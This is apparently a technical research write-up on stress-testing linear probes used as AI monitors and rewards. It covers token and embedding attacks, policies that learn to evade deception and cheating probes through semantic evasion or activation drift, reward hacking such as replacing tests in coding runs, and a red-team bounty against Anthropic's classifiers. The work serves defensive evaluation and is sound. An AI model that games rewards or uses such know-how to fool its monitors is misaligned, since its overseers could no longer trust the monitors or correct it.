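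In a real model, J depends on the whole input, and Chan and colleagues' results showed that the estimate for a token swap is rough. J also measures worst-case influence, which can extend over many more tokens than ordinary influence. In David and colleagues' tests, the effect of a typo mostly faded within about ten tokens. In *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, by contrast, a vector optimised on a 70-million-parameter model could control just as much text from 100 tokens away as from next to it. With about 2,000 tokens in between, it still controlled about eight tokens, a third of the original number. The two studies measured different things, but the typo results don't rule out an early part of the input affecting a probe at the end.

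### What is reachable and what a search finds

Let m(T) be the lowest score that any token attack could achieve, and m(E) the lowest that any embedding attack could achieve at the same positions. The ordering above is then m(E) ≤ m(T). But the lowest score a search finds may be well above the true minimum. If an embedding search reaches a score of 5, then m(E) is at most 5, but m(T) could be higher or lower than 5. So a failed embedding search does not prove that text can't fool the probe.

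*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (Akar, 2026) compared the two kinds of search on a harmless task, making a model answer in German. Each attack added either 20 tokens or 20 freely chosen vectors to a prompt and tried to match the activations that steering towards German would produce. Over 30 prompts, the vectors made Gemma-2-2B answer in German 97% of the time and Qwen3-1.7B 93%, compared with 53% and 80% for the tokens. Anyone can ask a chat model for German in plain words, so the 53% reflects the search and its target more than what text can achieve.

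With twice as much steering, the order reversed for Qwen: the tokens succeeded 97% of the time and the vectors only 70%, because with the vectors the model often returned nothing. Akar suspects that the steering had become too strong for the model to produce sensible output. The best vectors for producing German must do at least as well as the best tokens, but the search selected vectors for how closely they matched the target activations, and a closer match evidently didn't always mean more German. The same can happen with a probe if a search minimises the probe's score and the developer then counts only the cases in which the model still gives a useful answer.

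Replacing each optimised vector with the nearest token produced no German. When Mishra and colleagues looked for the tokens whose activations were closest to the steered ones, they usually got back the original prompt, and the model behaved as if nobody had steered it. In both studies, a successful attack on vectors or activations was not a useful starting point for a text attack.

Text can still lead to the same behaviour as steering without producing the same activations. When Mishra and colleagues put enough worked examples in the prompt, the model's behaviour changed much as it did under steering. But the activations moved further from the steered ones as the number of examples grew. A probe might give quite different readings on the two sets of activations, so testing it on steered activations does not show how it would perform on the prompts.

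The eight input tokens needed for each output token in Fort's token attack also depend on the search, which went through the positions once, trying the whole vocabulary at each and keeping the best token. A better search might need fewer than eight, but it would still need at least one for arbitrary targets, because a vocabulary of size V gives only V^a input sequences of length a, and so at most V^a different outputs.

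An adversary's freedom to change the activations and its guidance on how to change them are separate advantages. An embedding attacker gets a derivative for every number it controls, but often puts the model in states that no text produces. A policy trained with a live-probe reward has more freedom but much weaker guidance. Putting the probe in the loss improves the policy's guidance without adding freedom. In Fel and colleagues' puzzle, this was enough to bring the original probe close to chance.

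### When an embedding attack is a useful upper bound

If a strong search over all possible embedding vectors at every position an outsider controls finds none that fool the probe, a text attack probably can't fool it either. A successful embedding attack is much less informative about text attacks. Mishra and colleagues tested a version of Llama-3-8B that its developers had trained to withstand changes to its activations. It complied with none of 572 harmful requests under a simple text attack and with 91% of them under steering. Steering gives different access from setting embeddings, but the problem is the same, because an upper bound of 91% is nearly useless when the text attack never succeeded.

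Attacks with more access may still be good predictors of how vulnerable a model is to text attacks. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested 65 versions of Llama-3-8B from which they or others had tried to remove certain knowledge, and measured how much of it each attack recovered. Models that were more vulnerable to embedding attacks also tended to be more vulnerable to text attacks. The better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much as the best of five text attacks on 64 of the 65 models. It did the same on 60 models when compared with further text attacks from the UK AI Security Institute, which most of the team had not seen.

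That makes fine-tuning a cautious estimate in practice, but the exceptions mean it is not a guarantee. Typing is a special case of setting embeddings, but not of fine-tuning. All 65 models also came from the same original model, and none of the attacks had to fool a probe.

Developers can tighten the embedding bound without invalidating it by allowing only weighted averages of the stored embeddings, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1, instead of any vector. These averages include every token's embedding but exclude vectors far from the vocabulary. In the linear example above, the lowest score among them is always at one of the tokens, so the bound would be exact. In a real model it would be looser. Proving any such bound requires finding the true minimum, which is usually intractable, so in most cases a developer will have only the result of a search.

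### Constraints that shrink the sets

Requiring fluent text rules out most token inputs, but the requirement has no direct equivalent for embedding vectors that match no word. It therefore makes text attacks harder without changing the embedding bound, so the bound is less informative about what text attacks can achieve. Requiring intact behaviour restricts both kinds of attacker, since the model still has to give the answer they want. This requirement limits a policy trained with a score on its own activations much less, because the policy can rotate those activations without changing its behaviour.

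A KL penalty limits how often a policy can write unusual texts, but a policy can go from rarely fooling the probe to always fooling it with only a small divergence per token. Suppose the starting model writes a text that fools the probe once in 10,000 attempts. A policy that writes only such texts, with the same relative probabilities, has a divergence from the starting model of log(10,000), or about 9.2. Over a 500-token answer, that is less than 0.02 per token, the level that Prasad and colleagues' policy stayed under on factual claims.

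An attacker facing several probes has to get past all of them at once. If K linear probes have weight vectors at right angles to each other and equal margins m, the shortest shift that does this has length m√K, so sixteen probes make the distance only four times as long as one. The distance is shorter if the weight vectors point in similar directions and longer if they point in partly opposing ones. Adding probes probably hinders an attacker with only text access the most, because they have to find a single token swap that gets past every probe.

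A KL penalty and 16 frozen probes did not prevent evasion in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, even when used together. The penalty covered only benign exchanges, so it did little to directly restrict activations during harmful ones.

Limiting how far activations drift during training would bound the change in the probe's score. Chu (2026), in *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that if a scoring function changes by at most L per unit of distance, drift can change its output by at most L times the distance the activations have moved. For a linear probe, L is ||w||, so if training kept every activation within a distance D of the starting model's activation for the same text, drift could change the score by at most ||w||D. With ||w|| = 5 and D = 0.5, that is 2.5 points. Enforcing the limit would require running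 the starting model on the same texts, and a developer who did that could use a frozen-copy reward instead.

Chu also reports that a learned reward function's output varied far more during training when the function read the policy's own activations (variance 0.087) than when it read a frozen copy's (0.002). The frozen copy's variance should be exactly zero on identical text, so the measure apparently includes something besides drift and is weak evidence about the size of the effect.

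### Which tests bound which reward

The table below gives bounds on the largest error in the probe's score that the policy could reach. A lower bound means the error can be at least that large, and an upper bound means it can't be larger. Training may produce an error much smaller than either bound. An attack or training run counts towards a lower bound only if an independent check confirms that the behaviour hasn't improved as much as the score suggests.

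| Probe reward | Lower bound | Upper bound | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen-copy reward | Misjudged answers from a text attack or a training run with this reward | A proven limit over all embeddings at every position in the answer | The result of an embedding search, whether it succeeds or fails; evasion through drift in a policy's own activations |
| Live-probe reward | A run with this reward or with a gradient through the probe; misjudged answers that the policy could learn to write without drift | The frozen-copy limit plus ‖w‖D, if training enforces a maximum drift of D | Any embedding attack on the starting model, even with a proven limit |
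| Gradient through the probe | The same tests as for a live-probe reward | The same limit as for a live-probe reward, with the same enforced D | Any embedding attack on the starting model; a live-probe run in which the policy did not evade the probe |

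## Choosing attack budgets

Finding no failures is evidence of a probe's robustness only against attacks that use no more effort than the search did, so every test needs a stated budget. A single number can't set the budget for all three adversaries, because a budget limits both how much an adversary can change and how much it can learn about the probe during the attack. An adversary can be allowed a lot of one and little of the other.

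The table in the first section gave the basic units: tokens and queries for text; vectors, distance and optimisation steps for embeddings; and samples, training steps and KL for a policy. A text-only attacker's budget also needs a limit on how odd the text may look and, if people do the testing, on the hours they spend. A policy's budget also needs the probe's weight in the reward.

### Three budgets in bits

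One could try to compare the budgets by converting them all to bits. Suppose the attacks are an edit of 20 tokens in a 200-token message, 20 freely chosen vectors, and a training run of 400 steps with 256 samples each, the size of Wong and colleagues' coding runs. As in the earlier example, the attacked model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and vectors with 512 entries of 16 bits. The policy has 4 billion weights of 16 bits. The figure for the policy's feedback uses an estimate of one bit per episode (a sampled text with its reward) from *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a Thinking Machines Lab article on more efficient ways to fine-tune models.

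| Budget | Freedom | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 20 edited tokens | About 400 bits (312 for the tokens, 90 for their positions) | At most 1 bit per yes-or-no query |
| 20 free vectors | 163,840 bits | 10,240 derivatives per gradient step |
| 400 steps of 256 samples | 64 billion bits | About 102,400 bits for the whole run |

The 163,840 bits for the vectors measure how many inputs an attacker could submit, while the 102,400 bits for the run measure how much the policy can learn from its rewards. The two measures are linked in one way, because the reward bits also limit how many policies the run can produce. With a fixed random seed, the probe affects the final weights only through the rewards, so 102,400 yes-or-no rewards can lead to at most 2^102,400 different policies. Those policies are a tiny fraction of all possible weight settings, but the bound doesn't limit how far any of them can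 be from the starting policy.

Two measures of an attacker's freedom may not be comparable. By the formula in Meyer and colleagues' proof, halving the distance that vectors may move removes about one bit per entry, or 6% of the 163,840 bits. Yet to first order, it halves the largest possible change in the probe's score.

A fluency limit reduces a text attacker's freedom far more than allowing fewer edits would. Thinking Machines Lab puts a language model's usual loss at around one bit per token. At that rate, 20 tokens of ordinary text carry about 20 bits, so there are roughly a million likely passages of that length, compared with 2^312 possible ones. A tester can enforce such a limit by capping the average loss that a separate language model gives the altered text. How tight the cap is depends on that model. In Chan and colleagues' experiment, GPT-2's loss on unaltered Wikipedia passages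 was 3.92 nats (about 5.66 bits) per token, or 113 bits for 20 tokens, so a cap at GPT-2's normal loss would be much looser than one at one bit per token.

Compute is the closest thing to a common unit for attack budgets, but it is a poor measure of how much information the attacker gets. A training step takes about three times the arithmetic of a forward pass because it also computes derivatives for the activations and weights. An embedding attacker can skip the derivatives for the weights, so each gradient step takes about as much compute as two forward passes. A search of 1,000 gradient steps therefore takes about as much compute as running the probe on 2,000 texts of the same length. Those 2,000 queries return 2,000 verdicts, while 1,000 gradient steps on 20 vectors return more than 10 million derivatives.

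### What one episode can reveal

The estimate of one bit per episode comes from the form of the policy-gradient update. For one sampled text, the update is the text's advantage (its reward minus the average for its group) multiplied by the direction in weight space that makes the text more probable. That direction depends on the policy and the text, but not on the reward function. The update therefore carries information about the reward function only through the advantage, and an advantage that can take B values carries at most log₂ B bits. In Thinking Machines Lab's main example, a model trains on about 10,000 maths problems with 32 answers each, so at one bit per answer it receives about 320,000 bits.

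The argument assumes an ordinary policy gradient and a single reward at the end of each text. It gives an upper bound, and the true amount can be zero, for example if the starting policy never earns any reward.

The convention of counting one bit per answer also fits some probe rewards better than others. A penalty that depends only on whether the probe flags an answer conveys at most one bit about the probe, and less if flags are rare. If the probe flags 5% of answers, each result carries at most 0.29 bits on average, or about 29,000 bits over the 102,400 answers. A graded penalty with 256 distinguishable levels could carry up to 8 bits per answer, or 819,200 in all. Two runs of the same length can therefore differ almost thirtyfold in the feedback they allow, so a stated budget should include the form of the penalty.

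For comparison, a linear probe with 4,096 weights of 16 bits takes 65,536 bits to store. A long run might in principle convey enough information to reconstruct the probe, but evading it takes much less, as GPT-5's success in Blandfort and Graham's tests showed. The 2026 essay *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* starts from the similar puzzle that reinforcement learning works on language models even though hundreds of thousands of tokens may receive a single pass or fail. A likely explanation in both cases is that the model can already produce the behaviour, and the feedback only has to select it.

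Restricting the number of trainable weights probably doesn't restrict a policy much either. When Thinking Machines Lab trained an 8-billion-parameter model on maths, the smallest possible LoRA adapter, with 3 million weights, did as well as full fine-tuning. That study didn't include training against a probe, but a developer shouldn't count a small adapter as a safeguard without testing it.

### Hours of human testing

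Developers often report tests by human attackers in hours, because token and query counts don't measure an attacker's skill. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a large test of this kind at Anthropic. The tested system protects Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. The final score for these exchanges combines the probe's and classifier's scores, with slightly more weight on the probe's.

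Anthropic paid outside testers up to $35,000 to find one approach that would work on eight target questions. To count as a high-risk vulnerability, an approach had to produce answers to more than five of the questions, each scoring at least half as high for detail as an unprotected model's answer. In an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, the testers found one such vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover. Nobody found an approach that met the standard on all eight questions.

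Cunningham and colleagues use the number of high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand attempts as their main measure, because their four test campaigns differed in size.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 |
| Two-stage classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 |
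| Probe, then probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 |

The last system has the lowest rate, but that rate is based on only one discovery. If testers found vulnerabilities independently at the two-stage system's rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up one or none 48% of the time. At the oldest system's rate, the chance would still be 12%. The campaigns also differed because Anthropic changed the bounties and replaced four of the eight questions for the last two systems. The result supports the claim that the new system is hard to defeat at this level of effort, but only weakly supports the claim that it is harder to defeat than its predecessor. The rate is for the probe and classifier together, so it doesn't give a separate figure for the probe.

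Anthropic estimated the total of 1,736 hours from server logs in five-minute blocks, which probably leaves out time that testers spent thinking away from the system. The average of 114 attempts per hour suggests that at least some testers used scripts. With considerable effort and automated tools, expert testers outside the bounty programme found approaches that worked on all the questions for the two-stage system, when the bounty programme had found none. A budget of 1,736 hours can therefore be interpreted only by knowing who did the testing, what tools they had and what they stood to earn.

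### Best-of-n as a cheap test

Semantic evasion depends only on the text, so a developer can look for it without training anything. The starting model writes n answers to each prompt, a probe on the same model scores them, and the developer keeps the answer with the best score. An independent grader then compares the selected answers with ordinary ones. If selection improves the probe's score much more than it improves the grades, the probe is misjudging some of the selected answers, and drift can't be contributing because the weights never change.

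The budget of this test has a simple formula. Rank all the answers the model might write by their reward, and let u be an answer's position on a scale from 0 to 1. For an ordinary answer, u is uniformly distributed. The best of n has density n·u^(n−1), so its KL divergence from the uniform distribution is the average of log(n·u^(n−1)), or log n + (n − 1)·E[log u]. For the best of n, E[log u] is −1/n. This gives

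KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 16, it is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats per answer.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that this formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper bound. If a model has two equally likely answers and the reward prefers one, the true divergence can never exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is. The formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the model's most likely answer. With n = 16 and no answer likelier than one in a million, the error is below 0.0005 nats. The formula is therefore safe to use for long answers, but a developer who applies it to one-word answers will overestimate the divergence the test reached.

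Best-of-n explores less than training because its KL divergence from the starting policy grows only with the logarithm of n. A trained policy that has moved 0.02 nats per token over a 500-token answer is 10 nats from its start, and best-of-n would need an n of about 60,000 to move that far. If one answer in 10,000 fools the probe, a long training run will sample several such answers, but a group of 16 will contain one for only about 0.16% of prompts.

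A developer can also reweight the same samples to predict the reward and independent grade of the best policy under a KL penalty. The weight on each of the starting model's answers is exp(r/β), as in the first section's formula for that policy. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) does this with 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts. The prediction becomes unreliable once a handful of answers have most of the total weight.

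The reward gained this way also has an exact expression. Under the optimal policy, log(π/π₀) equals r/β minus a constant. Taking its average under π and subtracting its average under π₀ removes the constant and gives

rise in reward = β · [KL(π ‖ π₀) + KL(π₀ ‖ π)].

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) uses this result to estimate the whole trade-off between reward and KL from the starting model's samples, before any training. But the estimated increase is in the probe's reward, so you need independent grades for the same samples to tell how much of it is real.

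### Over-optimisation curves

The classic measurements of proxy and true reward come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human judges. The researchers trained smaller reward models on its verdicts, optimised policies against these proxies, and tracked both scores. The proxy's score kept rising, while the true score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b for fitted constants, the true score followed

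d(a − b·d) for best-of-n, and d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning.

Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.2, values invented for illustration. The true score under best-of-n peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5 (6.25 nats), then falls back to zero by 25 nats. At n = 16 the score is 0.99 and still rising, so a developer who tested only there would see an improvement but not the later decline.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The true score fell, but it would have kept rising with the proxy's score, only more slowly, if the proxy's errors had been independent, well-behaved noise. The errors must therefore have had some structure that optimisation could exploit.

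Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n, both to raise the true score and to lower it. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL to compare optimisation methods. A best-of-16 test at 1.84 nats doesn't correspond to a training run at 1.84 nats, since some of the run's KL may come from changes that affect neither score. The two methods looked more alike when the researchers plotted the true score against the proxy score.

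Later studies have asked how the useful budget depends on the proxy's training data. In Aouad and colleagues' theory, the largest possible gain in true reward is

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, K is the KL budget, M is the number of labelled comparisons and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithm, a larger KL budget no longer raises the limit. More data help slowly. Even with p = 1, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data by only 24%. The same argument applied to 1,500 individually labelled texts, as many as the ETH Zurich and Tübingen study used to fit its harmfulness probes, puts the useful budget at 7.3 nats or less.

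That figure is a rough guide at best. The theory assumes that the rewards of different responses are independent, so nothing can be learned about unlabelled text from a label, but a useful probe does generalise to text it wasn't trained on. In the experiments, the predicted √(log M) fitted the best true score well (R² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy), but plain log M fitted almost equally well (0.990). The team tested best-of-n and reweighting and left policy training to future work.

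When researchers train policies against a proxy, the true reward doesn't always rise before it falls. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal-reasoning model on a proxy that favoured surface features such as citations and legal phrasing. Over about 15,000 episodes, the proxy's smoothed score climbed from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero, so there was no early peak at which to stop training. That run was also only about a seventh as long, in episodes, as one of Wong and colleagues' coding runs.

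Refreshing the proxy may not delay over-optimisation for long. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) reports on a reward model that learned only from an expert model's numerical scores. The policy over-optimised this reward model within 200 steps in every round of training, even though updates between rounds brought the reward model back into line with the expert. A reward model that also learned from the expert's written feedback lasted longer. A probe that learns only from labels is closer to the scores-only reward model, so a developer who plans to refit it should test how long each refitted version lasts.

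### Setting the budget for a policy

A test of a probe reward should be at least as demanding as the training run the developer plans. It should use at least as many updates, samples per update and random seeds, and give the probe the same weight in the reward.

Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, KL grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so a test half as long as the real run may reach only a quarter of its divergence. Wolf and colleagues trained their bug-writing generator for 30 steps, which was enough to show that the reward worked over that span but not what would happen after 400. Running the test past the planned length gives some margin but takes a lot of compute, and Wong and colleagues had enough to do it only for their easy problems.

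Light and heavy probe penalties fail in different ways, so a heavier penalty is not automatically a stricter test. The test therefore has to include the planned weight, preferably with a lower and a higher one. Wong and colleagues used weights of half, one and two times the reward for a correct answer. The threshold or scoring rule should match the planned run too, because it changes how much feedback the policy gets.

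Developers usually plan a single large run, but one test run without evasion is not enough to show that the large run will avoid it. If a share q of runs leads to evasion, the chance of seeing none in k runs is (1 − q)^k. At the usual 5% level, three runs without evasion are compatible with a true rate as high as 63%. Ten such runs lower that limit to 26%, and it takes 59 to get below 5%. Few developers can afford 59 full-length runs, so they should report the number of seeds and the highest evasion rate compatible with the results.

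The result should be a curve for each seed, measured at regular intervals and plotted against both the number of updates and the KL divergence. For a frozen-copy reward, KL is a reasonable measure of how far the texts have moved. A live-probe reward also needs the update count and a record of drift, because a policy can rotate its activations without changing the KL. If the real run later goes beyond the last tested point on either axis, the developer has to extend the test before relying further on the probe's score.

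## Measuring whether an attack succeeded

A low probe score after an attack or a training run has at least three possible explanations. The behaviour may have stopped, in which case the probe is right. The output may have degenerated into text that is neither harmful nor useful. Or the behaviour may have continued undetected by the probe. The score can be the same in all three cases, so telling them apart requires other measurements.

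An attack on a probe succeeds when the probe gives a misleading score, an independent label shows that the property the probe is meant to detect is unchanged, and the output still achieves the adversary's goal. For an outsider with a harmful request, that goal is a usable answer; for a policy that cheats on coding problems, it is the reward for passing the tests.

All three conditions have to hold for the same output. If 50 of 100 answers score low, 50 of the 100 are harmful, and 50 are usable, then the number of successful attacks could be anything from 0 to 50.

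Wong and colleagues give an example of why the task matters. In a run that collapsed, the policy answered a coding problem with a function that returned its input. The probe scored this answer 0.03 on the policy's activations, and representation drift accounted for a 0.65 fall in the score. This wasn't a successful attack on a monitor, because the answer contained no cheating to hide, but the reward still failed because it favoured a useless answer.

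General benchmarks can miss this kind of damage. The models in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* kept at least 95% of their benchmark performance while giving many broken answers to harmful prompts. Developers therefore have to check usefulness on the same outputs that the probe scored.

### Where the independent label comes from

The label is independent if its errors aren't correlated with the probe's. For cheating on code, developers can run the program and check whether it replaced the tests. Deception is harder to label. *Misalignment classifiers*, an essay on evaluating such detectors, points out that a wrong answer may be a lie or a mistake, and the text alone may not show which. To distinguish the two, the ETH Zurich and Tübingen study and *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for sabotage and deception, both elicit the model's belief separately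 and compare it with the answer the model gives under pressure. This works only if the model states its belief honestly when there is no pressure.

Developers often use a language model as the judge, and its errors can make failed attacks look successful. Suppose an attack yields 1,000 low-scoring texts, of which 20 are harmful. A judge that flags all 20 but also flags 5% of the harmless texts will count 69 successes, 49 of them false. Human labels on a sample of the texts can be used to estimate the judge's error rate. Wong and colleagues found that people agreed with their medical judge on 96% of 50 answers (95% interval 86.5% to 98.9%) and with their fact checker on 88.5% of 139 claims.

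### Recall for monitors

The most useful measure for a monitor is its recall at a fixed false-positive rate. AUROC is less useful because it doesn't change when all the scores shift equally.

Suppose harmless texts have an average score of 0 and harmful ones 3.3, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The AUROC is 0.99, and a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of the harmless texts and 83% of the harmful ones. If training then lowers every score by 3, the AUROC is still 0.99, but the same threshold flags only 2% of the harmful texts. Resetting the threshold would restore the monitor, but developers can't tell from the AUROC that they need to.

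Recall can also be poor without any shift. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), the best of five deception probes had an AUROC of 0.722 on unfamiliar data but caught only 7.5% of deceptive cases at a 1% false-positive rate. A higher AUROC didn't always mean higher recall. A probe with an AUROC of 0.685 caught 5.5% of cases, while one with 0.696 caught 3.3%.

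AUROC can also hide a probe's strengths. At a 1% false-positive rate on Qwen3.5-397B, the best probe in *Telling FIBS* flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after misbehaviour began than a monitor built on the language model Kimi K3. On a set of sabotage tasks, the AUROCs of probes and monitors were closer.

The false-positive rate also has to be measured on the right harmless texts. Wong and colleagues used their general deception probe's own validation data to set three thresholds, then measured the results on coding answers. The AUROC was 0.84 regardless of the threshold.

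| Intended false-positive rate | Actual rate on coding answers | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 13% |
| 5% | 9.6% | 51% |
| 10% | 39.7% | 88% |

Measuring a low false-positive rate takes many harmless examples. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* does not report recall at a 1% false-positive rate for test sets with fewer than 100 harmless examples, because a single false alarm would already exceed the limit. Even 100 examples are barely enough, since one false alarm among them is compatible with a true rate of up to 5.4%. Ten false alarms in 1,000 examples put the true rate between about 0.5% and 1.8%.

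AUROC is still suitable for some purposes, such as measuring how well activations separate truth from lies. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) uses it this way and leaves strict false-positive limits to future work. A refitted probe's AUROC also helps show whether a trained model still represents a property, while recall at the old threshold shows whether the existing monitor still works.

### The gap for rewards

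For a reward, the main measure is the gap between the gain in the probe's score and the gain in the true objective. Write ŝ(K) for the average probe score after a training budget of K, with higher scores for better answers, and q(K) for the average true quality. Then

gap(K) = [ŝ(K) − ŝ(0)] − [q(K) − q(0)].

The two gains must be in the same units. They already are if the probe estimates the probability of a yes-or-no label. Otherwise, developers can divide each gain by that measure's standard deviation over the starting model's answers. If a behaviour appears only during training, as cheating did in Wong and colleagues' coding environment, developers should compare the model with one from the same step of a run without the probe.

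Developers should plot the gap against the budget, because true quality can peak and then fall. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues fitted the curve d(a − b log d), where d is again the square root of the KL divergence. This curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that learn directly from preference pairs, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of true quality. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic fit. A developer with measurements at several checkpoints could use it to estimate the peak, although an estimate beyond the last checkpoint would be risky.

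Gao and colleagues found similar gaps between proxy and true scores for small and large policies, which suggests that testing a small policy, which needs less compute, may be informative. They also found that a KL penalty let a policy reach a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence, with no measurable improvement in the true score. So two runs at the same divergence may differ in probe score without differing in quality.

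The true objective also has to capture what the developer cares about. In Wong and colleagues' biography environment, training with the loophole raised the overall performance measure from 0.96 to 1.46. The score for detail rose from 0.30 to 0.96, but the share of correct facts fell from 0.23 to 0.11. For policies trained without the loophole, the share of correct facts was 0.49, but the overall score was at most about 1.4, the sum of their scores for detail, correctness and quality. The overall measure ranked the policies that invented facts above the more accurate ones. Reporting the component scores separately avoids this mistake.

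### One example through all the checks

Suppose a developer trains one coding policy for 400 updates with a live-probe penalty and another for 400 updates without it. The developer labels 200 answers from each policy by running hidden tests and checking for replaced tests. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that cheat and collect the reward | 180 | 120 |
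| Honest solutions | 20 | 50 |
| Broken or empty answers | 0 | 30 |
| Average probe estimate of cheating | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The probe estimates that the penalty lowers cheating by 60 points, but the labels show a drop of only 30 points, so the gap is 0.30. Half of the drop shown by the labels comes from broken answers. Suppose that at update 200 the probe estimated a drop of 45 points and the labels showed 35. Then the probe's score kept improving over the next 200 updates while the true result got worse, and the developer should have stopped earlier.

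With its original threshold, the probe flags 18 of the penalised policy's 120 cheating answers. The other 102 are successful attacks by the definition above. To find out why the probe missed them, the developer runs different probes on activations from different models. Each probe's threshold gives a 5% false-positive rate on harmless coding answers, measured after the penalised training for the refitted probes and before it for the others.

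| Cheating answers from | Probe | Activations from | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy without penalty | Original | Starting model | 90% |
| Policy without penalty | Original | Policy without penalty | 85% |
| Policy with penalty | Original | Starting model | 60% |
| Policy with penalty | Original | Policy with penalty | 15% |
| Policy with penalty | Refitted on the old labelled texts | Policy with penalty | 55% |
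| Policy with penalty | Refitted with new cheating answers added | Policy with penalty | 85% |
| Policy without penalty | Held-out | Starting model | 80% |
| Policy with penalty | Held-out | Starting model | 55% |
| Policy with penalty | Held-out | Policy with penalty | 50% |

On the starting model's activations, the original probe catches 90% of the ordinary cheating answers but only 60% of the penalised policy's cheating answers. This 30-point drop is semantic evasion. Running the probe on the penalised policy's activations for those same answers lowers the detection rate by another 45 points, to 15%, and this second drop is drift.

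Some drift occurs even without a penalty. It accounts for 5 points in this example but can be much larger. Dingeto (2026) found in *Train the Model, Not the Reader* that probes fell to near chance within 1,500 steps of continued training, although the model still held the information. Without a control run, a developer could mistake this ordinary drift for evasion.

Refitting the probe on the old labelled texts raises the share caught from 15% to 55%, close to the 60% on the starting model. This corrects nearly all the drift but none of the semantic evasion, because the old texts contain no examples of the new kinds of cheating. When half of the new cheating answers are added to the training data, the probe catches 85% of the other half. The policy's activations therefore still distinguish these answers from honest ones, and the earlier probes used the wrong direction.

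The same thing can happen without an adversary. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026), deception probes had AUROCs of 0.874, 0.706 and 0.606 on three datasets they weren't trained on. Probes trained on those datasets reached 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869.

If the refitted probe had failed even with new examples, the developer would have had to try a non-linear probe. If that probe worked, it would show that the information had moved into a form that linear probes can't read, as happened in Fel and colleagues' small network. If it also failed, that would suggest the information was gone. Dingeto produced an apparent loss of this kind by training a model to make its activations more like reconstructions of them from text. New probes lost accuracy too, but the model predicted text as well as before.

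Developers without labels can try to realign the activations instead. They run the same texts through both models and fit a map (a matrix plus a constant shift) from the new activations to the old ones. In Dingeto's experiments, such maps restored the original probe's performance in all nine cases, while rotation alone corrected only about half of the drift.

The held-out probe, which the developer kept out of training, lost 25 points because the texts changed and only 5 because of drift. The drift therefore mostly affected the probe used in the reward, while the new kinds of cheating evaded both probes.

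Other results would have meant different things. Where the policy has stopped cheating, the probe checks in this table use stored cheating answers.

| Behaviour, by independent label | Original probe on starting model | Original probe on trained model | Refitted probe on trained model | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gone, output useful | Catches it | Catches it | Catches it | The policy improved and the monitor still works |
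| Gone, output broken | Any result | Any result | Any result | The output degenerated |
| Gone, output useful | Catches it | Misses it | Catches it | The policy improved, but the old probe would miss a relapse |
| Unchanged, output useful | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it only with new examples | Semantic evasion |
| Unchanged, output useful | Catches it | Misses it | Catches it | Drift that refitting can repair |
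| Unchanged, output useful | Catches it | Misses it | Misses it even with new examples | The information is lost or in a form this kind of probe can't read |

Real results will often be mixtures, as in the worked example.

### What a few runs can show

As the previous section showed, ten runs without evasion still allow a true rate of about 26% at 95% confidence. For n such runs, the highest compatible rate is

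q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large.

Even zero failures in 60 runs therefore allow a rate of about 5%.

Results with some failures are also uncertain. Cheating emerged in four of the ten runs that Wong and colleagues screened with the true labels, and the exact 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate is 12% to 74%. Without a monitor, all ten runs on their standard problems ended in reward hacking, compared with six of ten on the easier set. If difficulty made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 9% of the time. Hacking also started later on the easier problems (p < 0.001), which is stronger evidence that difficulty matters.

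Collecting more answers from the same runs does little to reduce uncertainty about the average evasion rate, because the true rate can vary between runs. If it varies with a standard deviation of 0.2, this variation alone gives the average over ten runs a standard error of 0.063. Labelling 1,000 answers per run rather than 100 would improve the estimate for each run but hardly change the uncertainty in the average.

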